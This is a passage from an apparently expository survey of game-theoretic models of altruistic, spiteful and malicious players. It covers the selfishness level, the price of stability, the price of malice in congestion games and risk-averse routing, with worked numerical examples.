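Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, look for the same effect outside traffic. A large population of small players chooses between cooperating and defecting, and each player earns the average payoff from meeting everyone else. Two cooperators earn R each and two defectors earn P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

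W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Selfish players choose whatever pays them more, while altruists choose whatever raises W. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can lower W at equilibrium only if W is a convex function of u. Convexity means that a pair of cooperators and a pair of defectors together earn at least as much as two mixed pairs. If W is concave, it has a single peak, and altruists can only move the population towards it. If W is convex, it can have a valley in the middle where altruists get stuck.

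Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20. Selfish players always defect, so the average payoff is 20 if everyone is selfish. Two cooperators earn 42 together and two defectors earn 40, but a mixed pair earns only 23. The average payoff is lowest, at about 16, when 17/36 of the players (about 47%) cooperate. Altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting at that point, so it is an equilibrium if at least that share of the population is altruistic. The average payoff there is 20% lower than when everyone is selfish.

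This equilibrium is fragile, because a few more cooperators would make every altruist prefer to cooperate. But the outcome in which all altruists cooperate can be almost as bad. If altruists are 60% of the population and all cooperate, the average payoff is 16.3. It would rise to 20 if they all defected together, but each altruist strictly prefers to cooperate because one more defector would lower W. Cooperation by all altruists gives a higher average payoff than universal defection only if they are more than 94% of the population. If they are less than 47%, they defect like everyone else.

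## How much altruism is needed to make the best outcome stable?

Full altruists have no reason to leave a social optimum one at a time, because no switch can improve a total that is already the best possible. A smaller weight on the total is often enough. Apt and Schäfer define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest additive weight a at which some social optimum becomes a pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomisation) when each player maximises

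own payoff + a · total payoff.

The level is 0 if selfish players already have an optimal equilibrium. It is infinite if no finite weight makes the best outcome stable, in which case only full altruism (α = 1) does. If one weight works, so does every larger weight.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might earn 2 each and two defectors 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. A player who abandons mutual cooperation gains 1 but lowers the total from 4 to 3. If players give the total weight a in addition to their own payoff, that loss counts as a, so mutual cooperation is stable when a is at least 1. The selfishness level is therefore 1, which corresponds to α = ½.

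Hoefer and Skopalik had earlier asked how many players in a congestion game must be fully altruistic before an optimum becomes an equilibrium. They found an efficient way to calculate that number when each player picks a single resource. With the selfishness level, every player is instead equally altruistic.

### The appeal of leaving

The Prisoner's Dilemma calculation works for any game. Suppose that player i can leave an optimum s for an outcome s′ that pays i more. Writing Πᵢ for i's payoff and Π for the total, i stays if

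Πᵢ(s) + a·Π(s) ≥ Πᵢ(s′) + a·Π(s′),

which rearranges to

a ≥ [Πᵢ(s′) − Πᵢ(s)] / [Π(s) − Π(s′)].

Apt and Schäfer call the right side the appeal factor of the switch. It is the deviator's gain from the switch divided by the loss in welfare it causes.

The division fails if s′ is also an optimum, because the switch then leaves the total unchanged and no weight on the total can discourage it. Apt and Schäfer call an optimum stable if no player can gain by moving alone to another optimum. They prove that the selfishness level can be found by taking the largest appeal factor of any profitable switch from each stable optimum, then choosing the smallest of these values.

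A game with finitely many outcomes therefore has a finite level exactly when it has a stable optimum. Matching Pennies has none. In that game, one player wins a coin from the other if their coins match and loses one if they don't. The total is always 0, so every outcome is an optimum, and the loser can always gain by switching. Finite congestion games always have a stable optimum. They have a potential function, which falls whenever a player gains by moving. An optimum with the lowest potential among the optima is stable, because a player who gained by moving to another optimum would lower the potential further.

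The theorem is simpler on the α scale. If a player gains g by switching and lowers the total by L, the other players together lose g + L. The required weight a = g/L becomes α = g/(g + L), the deviator's gain divided by the harm to everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so α is again ½.

### Pots, claims and bills

In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of a budget to put into a common pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by c, which is greater than 1, and divides it equally. The total is highest when everyone contributes everything. A player who then withholds one unit keeps that unit but receives c/n less from the pot, for a gain of 1 − c/n. The pot pays out c less and the player has 1 more, so the total falls by c − 1. The ratio is the same for any amount withheld, so if n is greater than c, the selfishness level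 is

(1 − c/n)/(c − 1).

With ten players and a multiplier of 2, the gain is 0.8 and the loss is 1, so the level is 0.8, or α ≈ 0.44. Raising the multiplier to 3 lowers the level to 0.35. With 100 players and a multiplier of 2, the level is 0.98. Apt and Schäfer note that laboratory experiments have also found more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

A larger group has the opposite effect in the n-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cooperator pays a cost to give every other player a benefit, and the level is

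cost / (benefit · (n − 1) − cost).

With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the level of altruism needed is 1 for two players and 1/17 for ten. It falls because each extra player receives the full benefit, so cooperation does more good in a larger group. In the public goods game, a larger group instead splits the same payout among more players.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, selfish play causes a large loss, but a low level of altruism can be enough to make the best outcome stable. Two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus b for the player who made it and minus b for the other. Selfish players undercut each other until both claim 2, although they would get 100 each if both claimed 100. The price of stability is 50 for every b above 1.

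If both players claim 100 and one cuts their claim to 99, that player gains b − 1 and the total falls by 2. A deeper cut gains the player less and lowers the total more, so the level is (b − 1)/2. With a bonus of 2, the level is ½, and players who put weight α = ⅓ on the total can sustain claims of 100. The result depends on how small a cut players can make. If they could claim in steps of 0.01, cutting by one step would gain 1.99 and lower the total by 0.02, so the level would be 99.5.

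In fair cost sharing, where users split the price of each facility equally, suppose that every player picks one facility. A player who wants to leave a stable optimum must be sharing a facility with someone and must be moving to an unused one, since otherwise the total would not rise. Such a player pays at most half the highest price, c_max, and would pay at least the lowest, c_min. The selfishness level is therefore at most

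½ · c_max/c_min − 1,

or 0 if this is negative. To see that the bound is exact, suppose that one player must use a facility priced at 10 and another can share it or pay for their own at 2. Sharing is optimal, at a total of 10. Leaving saves the second player 3 and raises the total by 2, so the level is 1.5, or α = 0.6.

The bound does not depend on the number of players. It fails when players can choose several facilities at once, because two choices may then have almost the same social cost but very different costs for the player. If all prices are whole numbers, the level is at most ½ · L · c_max − 1, where L is the largest number of facilities that one player can choose.

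For congestion games whose delays have the form ax + b with whole-number a and b, the corresponding bound is

½ · (L · Δ_max − Δ_min − 1),

where Δ_max and Δ_min are the longest and shortest delays that a lone user can face on any road. A ten-driver example reaches it. Nine drivers must use a road whose delay in hours equals its number of users, and the tenth can join them or take a private road that always takes 18 hours. The total is 81 + 18 = 99 hours if the tenth driver stays away and 100 if they join. Joining saves that driver 8 hours and adds 1 hour to the total, so the level is 8.

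| Game | Selfishness level a | Altruism level α | Price of stability for selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Public goods, ten players, multiplier 2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Traveler's Dilemma, bonus 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 50 |
| Two players, facilities priced at 10 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| Ten drivers, private road of 18 hours | 8 | 0.89 | 1.01 |

### Hard to hold, but hardly worth holding

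The ten drivers need a lot of altruism to prevent a loss of about 1%, while the two travellers need only a little to avoid losing 98%. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any positive selfishness level and any price of stability above 1, there is a game that has both, so the two measures are unrelated.

The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperators earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns, say, 1.5 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting gains a player 0.5 and lowers the total from 2 to 1.5, so the level is 1. The payoff for mutual defection does not affect the level, but the price of stability is about 1.01 if that payoff is 0.99 each and 100 if it is 0.01 each.

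The selfishness level depends only on what happens when one player deviates from an optimum, while the price of stability depends on the equilibria of selfish players. In the two-driver game with a shortcut that takes half an hour per user, suppose that the highway takes 1.49 hours. The drivers' total is 1.99 hours if they split up and 2 hours if they share the shortcut. By switching to the shortcut, the highway driver saves 0.49 hours and adds 0.01 hours to the total, so the level is 0.49/0.01 = 49. If the highway took 1.5 hours, both arrangements would be optimal, and the level would be 0 because sharing is already stable.

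Adding the same constant to every payoff can change the price of anarchy but not the selfishness level. The selfishness level depends only on a player's gain from deviating and the resulting loss in social welfare, and the constant cancels out of both because they are differences.

### Games in which no finite weight works

In Apt and Schäfer's version of the Tragedy of the Commons, each player takes a fraction sᵢ of a shared resource and earns sᵢ · (1 − S), where S is the total fraction taken. The players' combined payoff is S · (1 − S), which is highest when S = ½. If two players take ¼ each and one of them increases their share to ¼ + ε, that player gains ¼ε − ε² and the combined payoff falls by ε². The appeal factor is the ratio of the gain to the loss, 1/(4ε) − 1, which is 24 for ε = 0.01 and 249 for ε = 0.001. It grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the selfishness level is infinite.

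Appeal factors grow without limit in this way at any optimum where the total payoff levels off smoothly while some player's own payoff is still rising. A small step by that player then barely reduces the total, but raises the player's own payoff in proportion to the step. This doesn't happen in the public goods game because its optimum is at the limit of what players can contribute, where the total falls in proportion to whatever a player withholds.

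An infinite level sounds as if altruism were useless here, but it only means that partial altruism never reaches the exact optimum. With weight a, the best equilibrium of the commons game has a total use of

S = (1 + a)/(1 + 1/n + 2a).

With ten selfish players, S is 0.91 and the optimal payoff is about 3.03 times what they get. The ratio falls to 1.09 at α = ½ and to 1.002 at α = 0.9. The group with α = 0.9 still counts as a failure under the selfishness level.

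Apt and Schäfer propose another measure that avoids the problem. It is the smallest ε such that, at some optimum, no player can raise their own payoff by more than a factor of 1 + ε. In the commons game with two players, a player can gain at most 12.5% by leaving the even split, so ε is 0.125. With ten players, a player who leaves it can triple their payoff, so ε is about 2.

Cournot competition has an infinite level for the same reason as the commons. Firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm gains by producing slightly more than its share of the output that maximises joint profit, and the resulting loss in joint profit is proportional to the square of the increase.

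In Bertrand competition, two firms set prices and the cheaper one serves the whole market. If both charge the price that maximises joint profit, each earns half of that profit. A firm that charges slightly less earns nearly all of it. As the price cut shrinks, the firm's gain approaches half the joint profit, while the loss in joint profit approaches zero.

The total in these two games counts only the firms' payoffs, so the "social optimum" is a cartel. Altruism between the firms would keep prices high at their customers' expense, and a low selfishness level would be bad for anyone whose payoff isn't counted.

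### The best equilibrium when altruism is partial

If players are less altruistic than the selfishness level requires, the price of stability gives the cost of the best equilibrium they still have. Chen and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same altruism level α, it is at most

(1 − α) · Hₙ + α

for fair cost sharing, where Hₙ = 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, and at most 2/(1 + α) for atomic congestion games with linear delays. Both bounds fall as α rises, although the price of anarchy of the same games rises.

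The proof for cost sharing uses the potential function Φ, the sum over all facilities of c · (1 + ½ + … + 1/x), where c is a facility's price and x is its number of users. When a player joins a facility with x users, Φ rises by c/(x + 1), which is what that player pays. When an altruistic player moves, (1 − α)·Φ + α·C therefore changes by the same amount as the player's perceived cost, where C is the social cost.

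If players start at the optimum and improve one at a time, each move lowers this potential, so they eventually stop at an equilibrium whose potential is no higher than that of the optimum. Φ lies between C and Hₙ · C, so the potential of any outcome lies between C and ((1 − α)·Hₙ + α)·C. The social cost at the equilibrium is therefore at most (1 − α)·Hₙ + α times the optimal cost. The same argument works for linear congestion games, where the potential lies between (1 + α)/2 · C and C if each delay equals the number of users.

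The bound holds for the best equilibrium and also for any equilibrium the players reach from the optimum. A designer can therefore start them at the optimum and let them move one at a time, each move lowering the mover's perceived cost, and the bound will apply where they stop.

Bilò finds the exact price of stability for linear congestion games by combining the potential inequality with the equilibrium condition in a linear programme. On the α scale, his result is

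(√3 + 1)/(√3 + α),

which falls from 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.58, to 1. The games that show it to be exact have only one equilibrium without randomisation, so choosing a better one is not an option.

| Altruism level α | Linear congestion, bound of Chen and colleagues | Linear congestion, exact value from Bilò | Cost sharing with ten players, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.93 |
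| ¼ | 1.60 | 1.38 | 2.45 |
| ½ | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| ¾ | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These values reach 1 only at full altruism, although every finite game of either kind has a finite selfishness level and so needs less than full altruism to have an optimal equilibrium. This is because the class contains games with arbitrarily high selfishness levels, and at any α below 1 some of them have no optimal equilibrium.

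Bilò's result shows that the price of stability rises again when players care more about others than about themselves (δ above ½). It is about 3.9 at δ = 0.9 and unbounded at δ = 1, when players ignore their own costs.

Too much altruism can make the best outcome unstable, as an example with two drivers shows. The first driver must use a road whose delay in hours equals its number of users. The second can join that road or use a private road that takes 100 hours. If they share the road, each spends 2 hours, for a total of 4. If the second driver cares only about the first, they take the private road to spare the first driver one hour, and the total is 101. The first driver has no choice, so this is the only equilibrium.

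### Other equilibria remain

Making the optimum an equilibrium does not ensure that players choose it. Apt and Schäfer consider a stricter definition, the smallest weight at which every equilibrium is optimal, and show that it is often infinite. In their example, a coordination game, two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. The selfishness level is 0, because both choosing A is already an equilibrium. But both choosing B is also an equilibrium at every weight, because neither player can change any payoff by switching alone.

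That bad equilibrium is fragile, since a player who thinks there is any chance that the other will choose A should choose A too. The Traveler's Dilemma has a more robust bad equilibrium, in which both players claim 2. A player who raises their claim loses the bonus b, and the total stays at 4, so at any altruism level below 1, both players strictly prefer to keep claiming 2. With a bonus of 2 and α = ⅓, any pair of matching claims from 2 to 100 is an equilibrium. This much altruism adds the best outcome and 97 others to the single equilibrium that selfish players had, so the price of stability falls from 50 to 1, while the price of anarchy stays at 50.

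The stricter definition does work for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any weight above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

### Making cooperation the best reply to everything

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), at King's College London, Google DeepMind and the University of Sussex, require this stronger property in general. They count a social dilemma as resolved only when a social optimum is dominant, meaning that each player's part in it is a best reply to anything the others do. Instead of assuming altruism, they have the players sign a contract before the game, under which each keeps a share s of their future reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest s for which the contract resolves the dilemma.

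In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always raises a player's own reward by 1 and lowers the other's by 3. Under the contract, the player keeps s of the gain and bears 1 − s of the other's loss, so they have no reason to defect if s ≤ 3·(1 − s). The level is therefore ¾. A player who keeps ¾ of their own reward and receives ¼ of the other's gives the other's reward one third the weight of their own, so α = ⅓. The selfishness level of this game corresponds to the same α, because the gain from defecting does not depend on what the other player does.

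The two measures give different results in Stag Hunt. Two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and if only one player cooperates, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator nothing. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But a player who expects the other to defect still prefers to defect, and removing that incentive requires each player to give the other a third of their rewards.

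Willis and colleagues object that the selfishness level does not explain where the extra payoff comes from. Apt and Schäfer partly answer this by rescaling their game so that payoffs still add up to the original total. Each player puts a share an/(1 + an) of their payoff into a common pool, which the players divide equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a selfishness level of ½, each player puts in half their payoff and gets back half the pool, so each keeps ¾ of their own payoff, as in the contract.

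In larger groups, equal sharing can make players give away more of their rewards than they need to. Suppose that three players sit in a circle and each can give up 1 to hand 3 to the next player. Each keeps a fraction s of their reward and splits the rest equally between the other two. A player who cooperates then loses s and gains 3(1 − s)/2 through their share of the next player's reward, so cooperation is worthwhile only if s is at most 3/5. If each player instead promises a quarter of their reward to the player whose cooperation benefits them, and nothing to the third, everyone can keep 3/4 and cooperation is still stable.

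Willis and colleagues call this higher figure the general self-interest level. Among all divisions of rewards that resolve the dilemma, they choose the one that leaves the largest share to the player who keeps least. In a circle of ten players, equal sharing leaves each with ¼ of their own reward, and in a circle of a hundred it leaves about 3%, while targeted transfers leave ¾ at any size. The circle needs an altruism level of ⅓ at every size, because a player can give the same weight to any number of others, whereas rewards given away have to be divided among the recipients.

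Targeting does not help, for example, when a cooperator's gift of 3 is divided equally among all the other players, because everyone then depends on everyone else. The general level equals the symmetrical level, and both fall towards 0 as the group grows.

Targeted transfers can also solve coordination problems that equal sharing does not. In one example, three players earn the most in total when exactly two of them cooperate. With equal sharing at s = 3/5, each of the three ways to do this is an equilibrium, but the players have no way to tell who should defect. If they agree on the defector beforehand, unequal transfers can make that arrangement dominant, though one player then keeps only 3/11 of their own reward.

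A linear programme finds the best transfers, with one constraint for each player and each combination of the other players' choices. The number of constraints more than doubles with every extra player. In a test, the calculation took 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each player added. For games with many moves, researchers instead estimate self-interest levels by training learning agents.

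The contract needs a currency that everyone values equally and a way to enforce the promises. Players also have to be willing to sign. In the game of Chicken, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn nothing, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator earns 1. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate can earn 4 by defecting without a contract but only 3 with one, so they have no reason to sign.

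## What can spiteful or malicious players do to everyone else?

Most of the bounds so far assume that α is between 0 and 1. For a spiteful player, α is negative, so harm to others counts as a gain. A driver with α = −½ would accept up to half an hour of extra travel to delay the others by a total of one hour. As α becomes more negative, the player's own cost matters less, until in the limit the player is malicious and cares only about hurting the others.

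### Altruism bounds below zero

The smoothness theorem allows a negative α, but the bounds that Chen and colleagues derive from it for particular games can fail when α is negative. For example, their bound for fair cost sharing, n/(1 − α), gives 6.7 for ten players with α = −½, but the true worst ratio is still 10. Suppose that each player uses a private facility that costs 1, and that a common facility, which also costs 1, is unused. A player who moves to the common facility alone still pays 1 and doesn't change what anyone else pays, so using the private facilities is an equilibrium at any level of spite. The group pays 10 in total, when it could pay 1 by sharing the common facility.

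Spite doesn't make the ratio worse than n either, as long as α is at least −1. Suppose a player switches to their part of the optimum. At an empty facility, they would pay the full price c. At a facility with x other users, they would pay c/(x + 1) and save the others c/(x + 1) in total, which a spiteful player dislikes at most as much as paying the same amount. These add up to at most c, because x is at least 1. Leaving the old facilities can only raise the others' bills, which a spiteful player doesn't mind. So at an equilibrium no player pays more than the cost of the whole optimum, and n players together pay at most n times that cost.

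In valid utility games, spite breaks the bound of 2. Suppose vendor B can only work at North, where the customers are worth 1. Vendor A can join B and take all the customers, or go to South, where the customers are worth 1.5. A selfish A goes to South. With α = −½, A subtracts half of B's earnings from its own, so it values South at 1.5 − ½·1 = 1. It also values North at 1, because B earns nothing if A is there. Both vendors working at North is therefore an equilibrium with a welfare of 1, when 2.5 is possible.

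### Mild spite in congestion games

For atomic congestion games with linear delays, the bound (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) also holds over a range of α just below zero. *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* describes a player by a number ρ, the weight the player gives each other user of a road. If a road's delay equals its number of users x, the player perceives a delay of 1 + ρ(x − 1). This is equivalent to the altruism model with ρ = 1 + α. A selfish player has ρ = 1, and a full altruist has ρ = 2 because the altruist also minds the delay other users suffer. A spiteful player has ρ below 1.

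The paper proves that the bound is exact down to ρ ≈ 0.626, or α ≈ −0.374. At that value the price of anarchy is about 2.15, the lowest for any α, compared with 2.5 for selfish players. The bound is exact even if all players have the same starting point and destination.

Spite can help in the three-player game. If every road has a delay equal to its number of users, selfish players can get stuck on the long routes, where their total delay is 2.5 times the optimum. A player who switches to the short route alone saves no time and adds one hour to the others' combined delay. Selfish players are indifferent to switching and altruists prefer not to, but a player with any spite prefers to switch. With α = −0.374, the other two then prefer to switch as well, since each now saves time, and the group reaches the optimum.

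Tolls give a more general explanation. With ρ = 0.626, a player perceives a road's delay as 0.374 + 0.626x. Dividing by 0.626 doesn't change any choice and gives x + 0.6, so the spiteful player acts exactly like a selfish player who pays a toll worth 0.6 hours on every such road, however busy it is. The total toll is highest on routes that use many roads. In the three-player game, players in the bad equilibrium take routes with three roads where two would do. Caragiannis and two colleagues had earlier designed tolls of this kind and shown that they bring the price of anarchy down to 2.15.

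The benefit stops because spiteful players also tolerate crowded roads. Congestion bothers them less when others suffer from it too. In the proof for altruists, the inequality

(5 + 4α)y² + (1 + 2α)x² − 3(1 + α)xy − 3αx − 3y ≥ 0

has to hold for every road with x users in the equilibrium and y in the optimum. For α between −0.374 and 1 it does, and the cases that set the bound are roads with one or two users. At α = −0.4 it fails, for example at x = 15 and y = 4. The roads that cause the trouble are large ones with nearly four times as many users as they should have.

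Milder spite also has a drawback. As α falls from 0 to −0.374, the worst equilibrium improves, but the price of stability rises from 1.58 to 2.01. A designer who can start players at the optimum would therefore prefer selfish players to spiteful ones, and altruistic players to either.

| Weight α | Atomic, worst equilibrium | Atomic, best equilibrium | Nonatomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
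| −0.125 | 2.40 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| −0.25 | 2.29 | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| −0.374 | 2.15 | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| −0.5 | at least 2.29 | at least 2.29 | 2.29 |
| −0.75 | at least 4.27 | at least 4.27 | 4.27 |

All the values are for linear delays and equally spiteful players. Kleer and Schäfer's paper on perception left the exact price of anarchy open for parameter values below −0.374. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) supplies the missing upper bound for sufficiently spiteful players, which completes the curve.

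### When each driver is negligible

*Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* bounds the price of anarchy in nonatomic traffic with linear delays by 4/(3 + 2α − α²), for both spiteful and altruistic drivers. The bound falls steadily from infinity at α = −1 to 1 at full altruism (α = 1), so more spite always makes it worse.

Pigou's two roads reach this bound if the highway takes only half an hour and α = −½. Selfish drivers would use the shortcut until half of them were on it, and everyone would travel for half an hour. Spiteful drivers perceive the shortcut's delay as x − ½x, because each slows the others by a total of x and counts half of that as a benefit. Even with all the traffic on the shortcut, it looks no worse to them than the highway, so they all take it and spend an hour travelling. The lowest possible average travel time is 0.4375 hours, with a quarter of the traffic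 on the shortcut, so the ratio is 2.29.

As α approaches −1, the perceived delay of a road whose delay is x approaches zero at any level of traffic. Drivers then keep choosing that road however slow it gets, and the price of anarchy grows without bound.

Spite affects the atomic and nonatomic games differently because they allow different kinds of bad equilibrium. In the nonatomic game, selfish drivers always overuse the shortcut, and spite makes this worse. In the atomic game, players can also be stuck in an arrangement that no one gains by leaving on their own, and a little spite gets them to leave.

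### The price of malice

A few malicious players may be enough to harm a group of ordinary selfish ones. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) studies nonatomic traffic in which one malicious player controls a share ε of the flow and routes it to maximise the average delay of the other drivers, who are selfish. The price of malice is the relative increase in the selfish drivers' delay divided by ε, when ε is very small. If it is 4, putting 1% of the traffic under malicious control makes the others' trips about 4% longer.

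Moscibroda and colleagues had used the same name in 2006 for a different quantity, the price of anarchy with a given number of malicious players divided by the price of anarchy with none. The worst cases with and without malicious players may come from different games, whereas Babaioff and colleagues compare the same game with and without malice. Moscibroda and colleagues also assume that selfish players are extremely cautious, each behaving as if all the attackers were aiming at him or her.

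A malicious player does the most damage by taking a long route that overlaps many short ones. Suppose that five parallel roads, each with a delay equal to its traffic, carry one unit each, and that connecting roads with no delay allow a driver to travel along all five in turn. Ordinary drivers each use only one road. If 1% of the traffic (0.05 units) becomes malicious and travels along all five, each road carries 0.99 units of ordinary traffic plus 0.05 of malicious traffic, and its delay rises by 4%. If the delay is x⁴, where x is the road's traffic, it rises by 17%. In general, m such roads with delay xᵈ give a price of malice of d(m − 1).

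### When malice helps

The price of malice can also be negative, which Babaioff and colleagues call the "windfall of malice". They first illustrate it with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for three players, who can cooperate, defect or inspect. Inspecting lowers the inspector's own payoff and hurts anyone who defects. No selfish player inspects, but a malicious one does, and the other two then cooperate.

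Their traffic example has no inspector. A trip has a first road, a middle section and a last road. The first and last roads each take x/2 hours when x units of traffic use them. The middle section offers a choice of two roads, each taking x hours. Two other roads always take one hour. One replaces the first road and the middle section, and the other replaces the middle section and the last road.

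One unit of selfish traffic takes the first road, splits between the two middle roads and takes the last road, which takes ½ + ½ + ½ = 1½ hours. A route with a one-hour road would also take 1½ hours. If 9% of the traffic becomes malicious, it takes every road that can get congested, including both middle roads, one after the other. This slows the middle section, and some selfish drivers switch to the one-hour roads, which let them skip either the first road or the last.

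| Quantity | All traffic selfish | 9% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the first and last roads, each | 1 | 0.97 |
| Traffic on each middle road | 0.5 | 0.515 |
| Selfish driver's travel time, in hours | 1.5 | 1.485 |

The drivers who switched take more traffic off the first and last roads than the malicious players add, so everyone's trip gets shorter. The gain here is only 1%, but it grows as the delays get steeper. For delays of degree d, the price of malice is −d/9, so it has no lower limit even though the network stays the same size.

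The malicious player mistakenly takes the others' routes as given. It chooses the routes that would do the most harm if the other traffic stayed where it is, but that traffic moves in response. A player who anticipated this would not choose those routes, so we can probably learn little from the windfall about a capable adversary.

### Malicious players who keep the others guessing

A malicious player can also eliminate the equilibria in which nobody randomises. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two identical roads of delay x², one unit of selfish traffic and one unit of malicious traffic. The selfish drivers want to balance the load, but the malicious player wants to unbalance it because delay rises ever more steeply with traffic, so it always puts its whole unit on one road. If the selfish drivers can predict which road, they avoid it and the malicious player follows them, as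 in Matching Pennies.

An equilibrium does exist if the malicious player chooses its road by tossing a coin. The selfish drivers split evenly, and each has a delay of 0.25 half the time and 2.25 the other half. The average is 1.25, compared with 1 if both units of traffic were selfish. Babaioff and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which only the malicious player randomises always exists when delays are continuous. If delays are linear, or rise more and more slowly as traffic increases, the malicious player doesn't need to randomise.

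### How much harm a network allows

In the five-road example, a single malicious driver does the harm of five ordinary ones by using five roads that ordinary drivers use one at a time. Meir and Parkes turn this observation into a limit on the harm that any traffic can do, using a number they call the serial-parallel width of a network. They need two definitions:

- A set of roads is parallel if it belongs to a minimal cut, meaning a set of roads whose closure separates the start from the destination, with no road in it closed unnecessarily.
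- A set of roads is serial if one route contains all of them.

The width is the largest number of roads in one minimal cut that a single route can use. In the five-road example it is 5, because the five roads form a minimal cut and the long route uses all of them. Braess's network has two routes of two roads each, plus a link from the middle of one to the middle of the other. A driver who takes the link uses the first road of one route and the last road of the other. Closing those two roads blocks every route, so the width is 2. Series-parallel networks have width 1, and Meir and Deligkas prove in a companion paper that no other acyclic networks do.

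The externality theorem bounds the equilibrium cost of a group of drivers who make the same trip and judge roads in the same way. If the width of the network they can use is at most k, their cost is at most what it would be in equilibrium if the network carried k times as much traffic, all of their type. The bound holds however the other drivers choose their routes, whether they are altruistic, mistaken or malicious.

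The proof is by contradiction. Let r be the total traffic, and suppose that the group's cost is higher than in the comparison game, where k·r drivers of the group's type share the network.

1. Every route that drivers use in the comparison game must now cost the group more than it did there. Otherwise, members of the group would take it.
2. So each of these routes contains at least one road that is slower than in the comparison game, and therefore busier.
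3. Together, these busier roads block all the routes in use in the comparison game. Keep only as many as are needed to do so, which leaves a minimal cut.
4. All k·r drivers of the comparison game had to cross this cut, so its roads carried at least k·r in total. They now carry more than that.
5. But there are only r drivers now, so some driver must use more than k roads of the cut on one route. Those roads are both parallel and serial, so the width is more than k, which contradicts the assumption.

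On series-parallel networks, k is 1, so the comparison game has the same amount of traffic as the real one. Replacing some ordinary drivers with malicious ones therefore cannot make the remaining ordinary drivers worse off, and the price of malice is never positive. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who add to the existing traffic, since more cars mean more delay whatever their drivers' motives.

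The limit grows quickly for wider networks. With linear delays, k times as much traffic causes at most k² times the total delay when routed optimally, and selfish routing increases that by at most another factor of 4/3. If everyone makes the same trip, the ordinary drivers' average delay is therefore at most 4k/3 times the lowest possible average. For Braess's network, this bound is 2.67.

Meir and Parkes prove that the theorem cannot be improved for any network of width 2 or more, but their worst cases involve a lot of bad traffic. Suppose one unit of traffic uses the five roads of the earlier example, each with a delay in hours equal to its traffic. If everyone is ordinary, each road carries a fifth of a unit and the trip takes 12 minutes. If nearly all the traffic takes the long route, every road carries nearly a whole unit, and the few ordinary drivers need almost an hour. Five times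 as much ordinary traffic would cause about the same delay.

The theorem gives the same limit whether 1% or 99% of the traffic is malicious, so it provides little information about the first few attackers in a wide network, the case that the price of malice measures. Babaioff and colleagues left an upper bound for that case as an open problem.

### Arbitrary behaviour in valid utility games

Valid utility games have a stronger guarantee against bad behaviour. As Chen and colleagues report, Blum and colleagues proved that the bound of 2 still holds when players who minimise their regret are joined by others who behave arbitrarily.

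The proof is nearly the same as the earlier one for altruists. Let H be the best welfare that the regret-minimising players could reach by themselves. Gᵢ is still the amount that player i's part of the optimum would add to what the others are doing, but the optimum is now the one that gives H, and the others include the arbitrary players. A player without regret earns at least Gᵢ on average, because they could have chosen that part every time. The rest of the proof follows with H in place of the optimal welfare, so average welfare is at least half of H.

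The example of the spiteful vendor is consistent with this guarantee, because H excludes whatever the arbitrary players could have contributed. Vendor B alone can reach a welfare of 1 at North, and welfare is still 1 when A moves there and takes B's customers. H does not include the 1.5 that A could have added at South. A can still reduce B's income from 1 to 0, because the guarantee protects total welfare and not the payoffs of the players who behave well.

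## What does risk aversion do when delays are uncertain?

Risk-averse drivers care only about their own trips, but they dislike not knowing how long a trip will take. Their aversion lowers everyone's average travel time when selfish drivers would otherwise overuse an unpredictable road, because it moves some of them to other roads. It raises the average when the unpredictable road relieves congestion elsewhere, because drivers who avoid that road crowd the rest of the network.

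### Two ways to penalise uncertainty

In the usual model, the traffic is nonatomic and everyone makes the same trip. A road e takes dₑ(fₑ) hours on average, plus a random disturbance with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σₑ(fₑ). The disturbances on different roads are independent. Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014), in *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, study two kinds of perceived cost for a route, both borrowed from finance:

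mean-variance: Σ dₑ(fₑ) + γ · Σ σₑ(fₑ)²

mean-deviation: Σ dₑ(fₑ) + γ · √(Σ σₑ(fₑ)²)

The sums run over the roads in the route. In the first formula, γ has the unit "per hour" because the variance is in hours squared. For example, a route with an average time of 1 hour and a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of half an hour) feels like 1½ hours to a driver with γ = 2 per hour.

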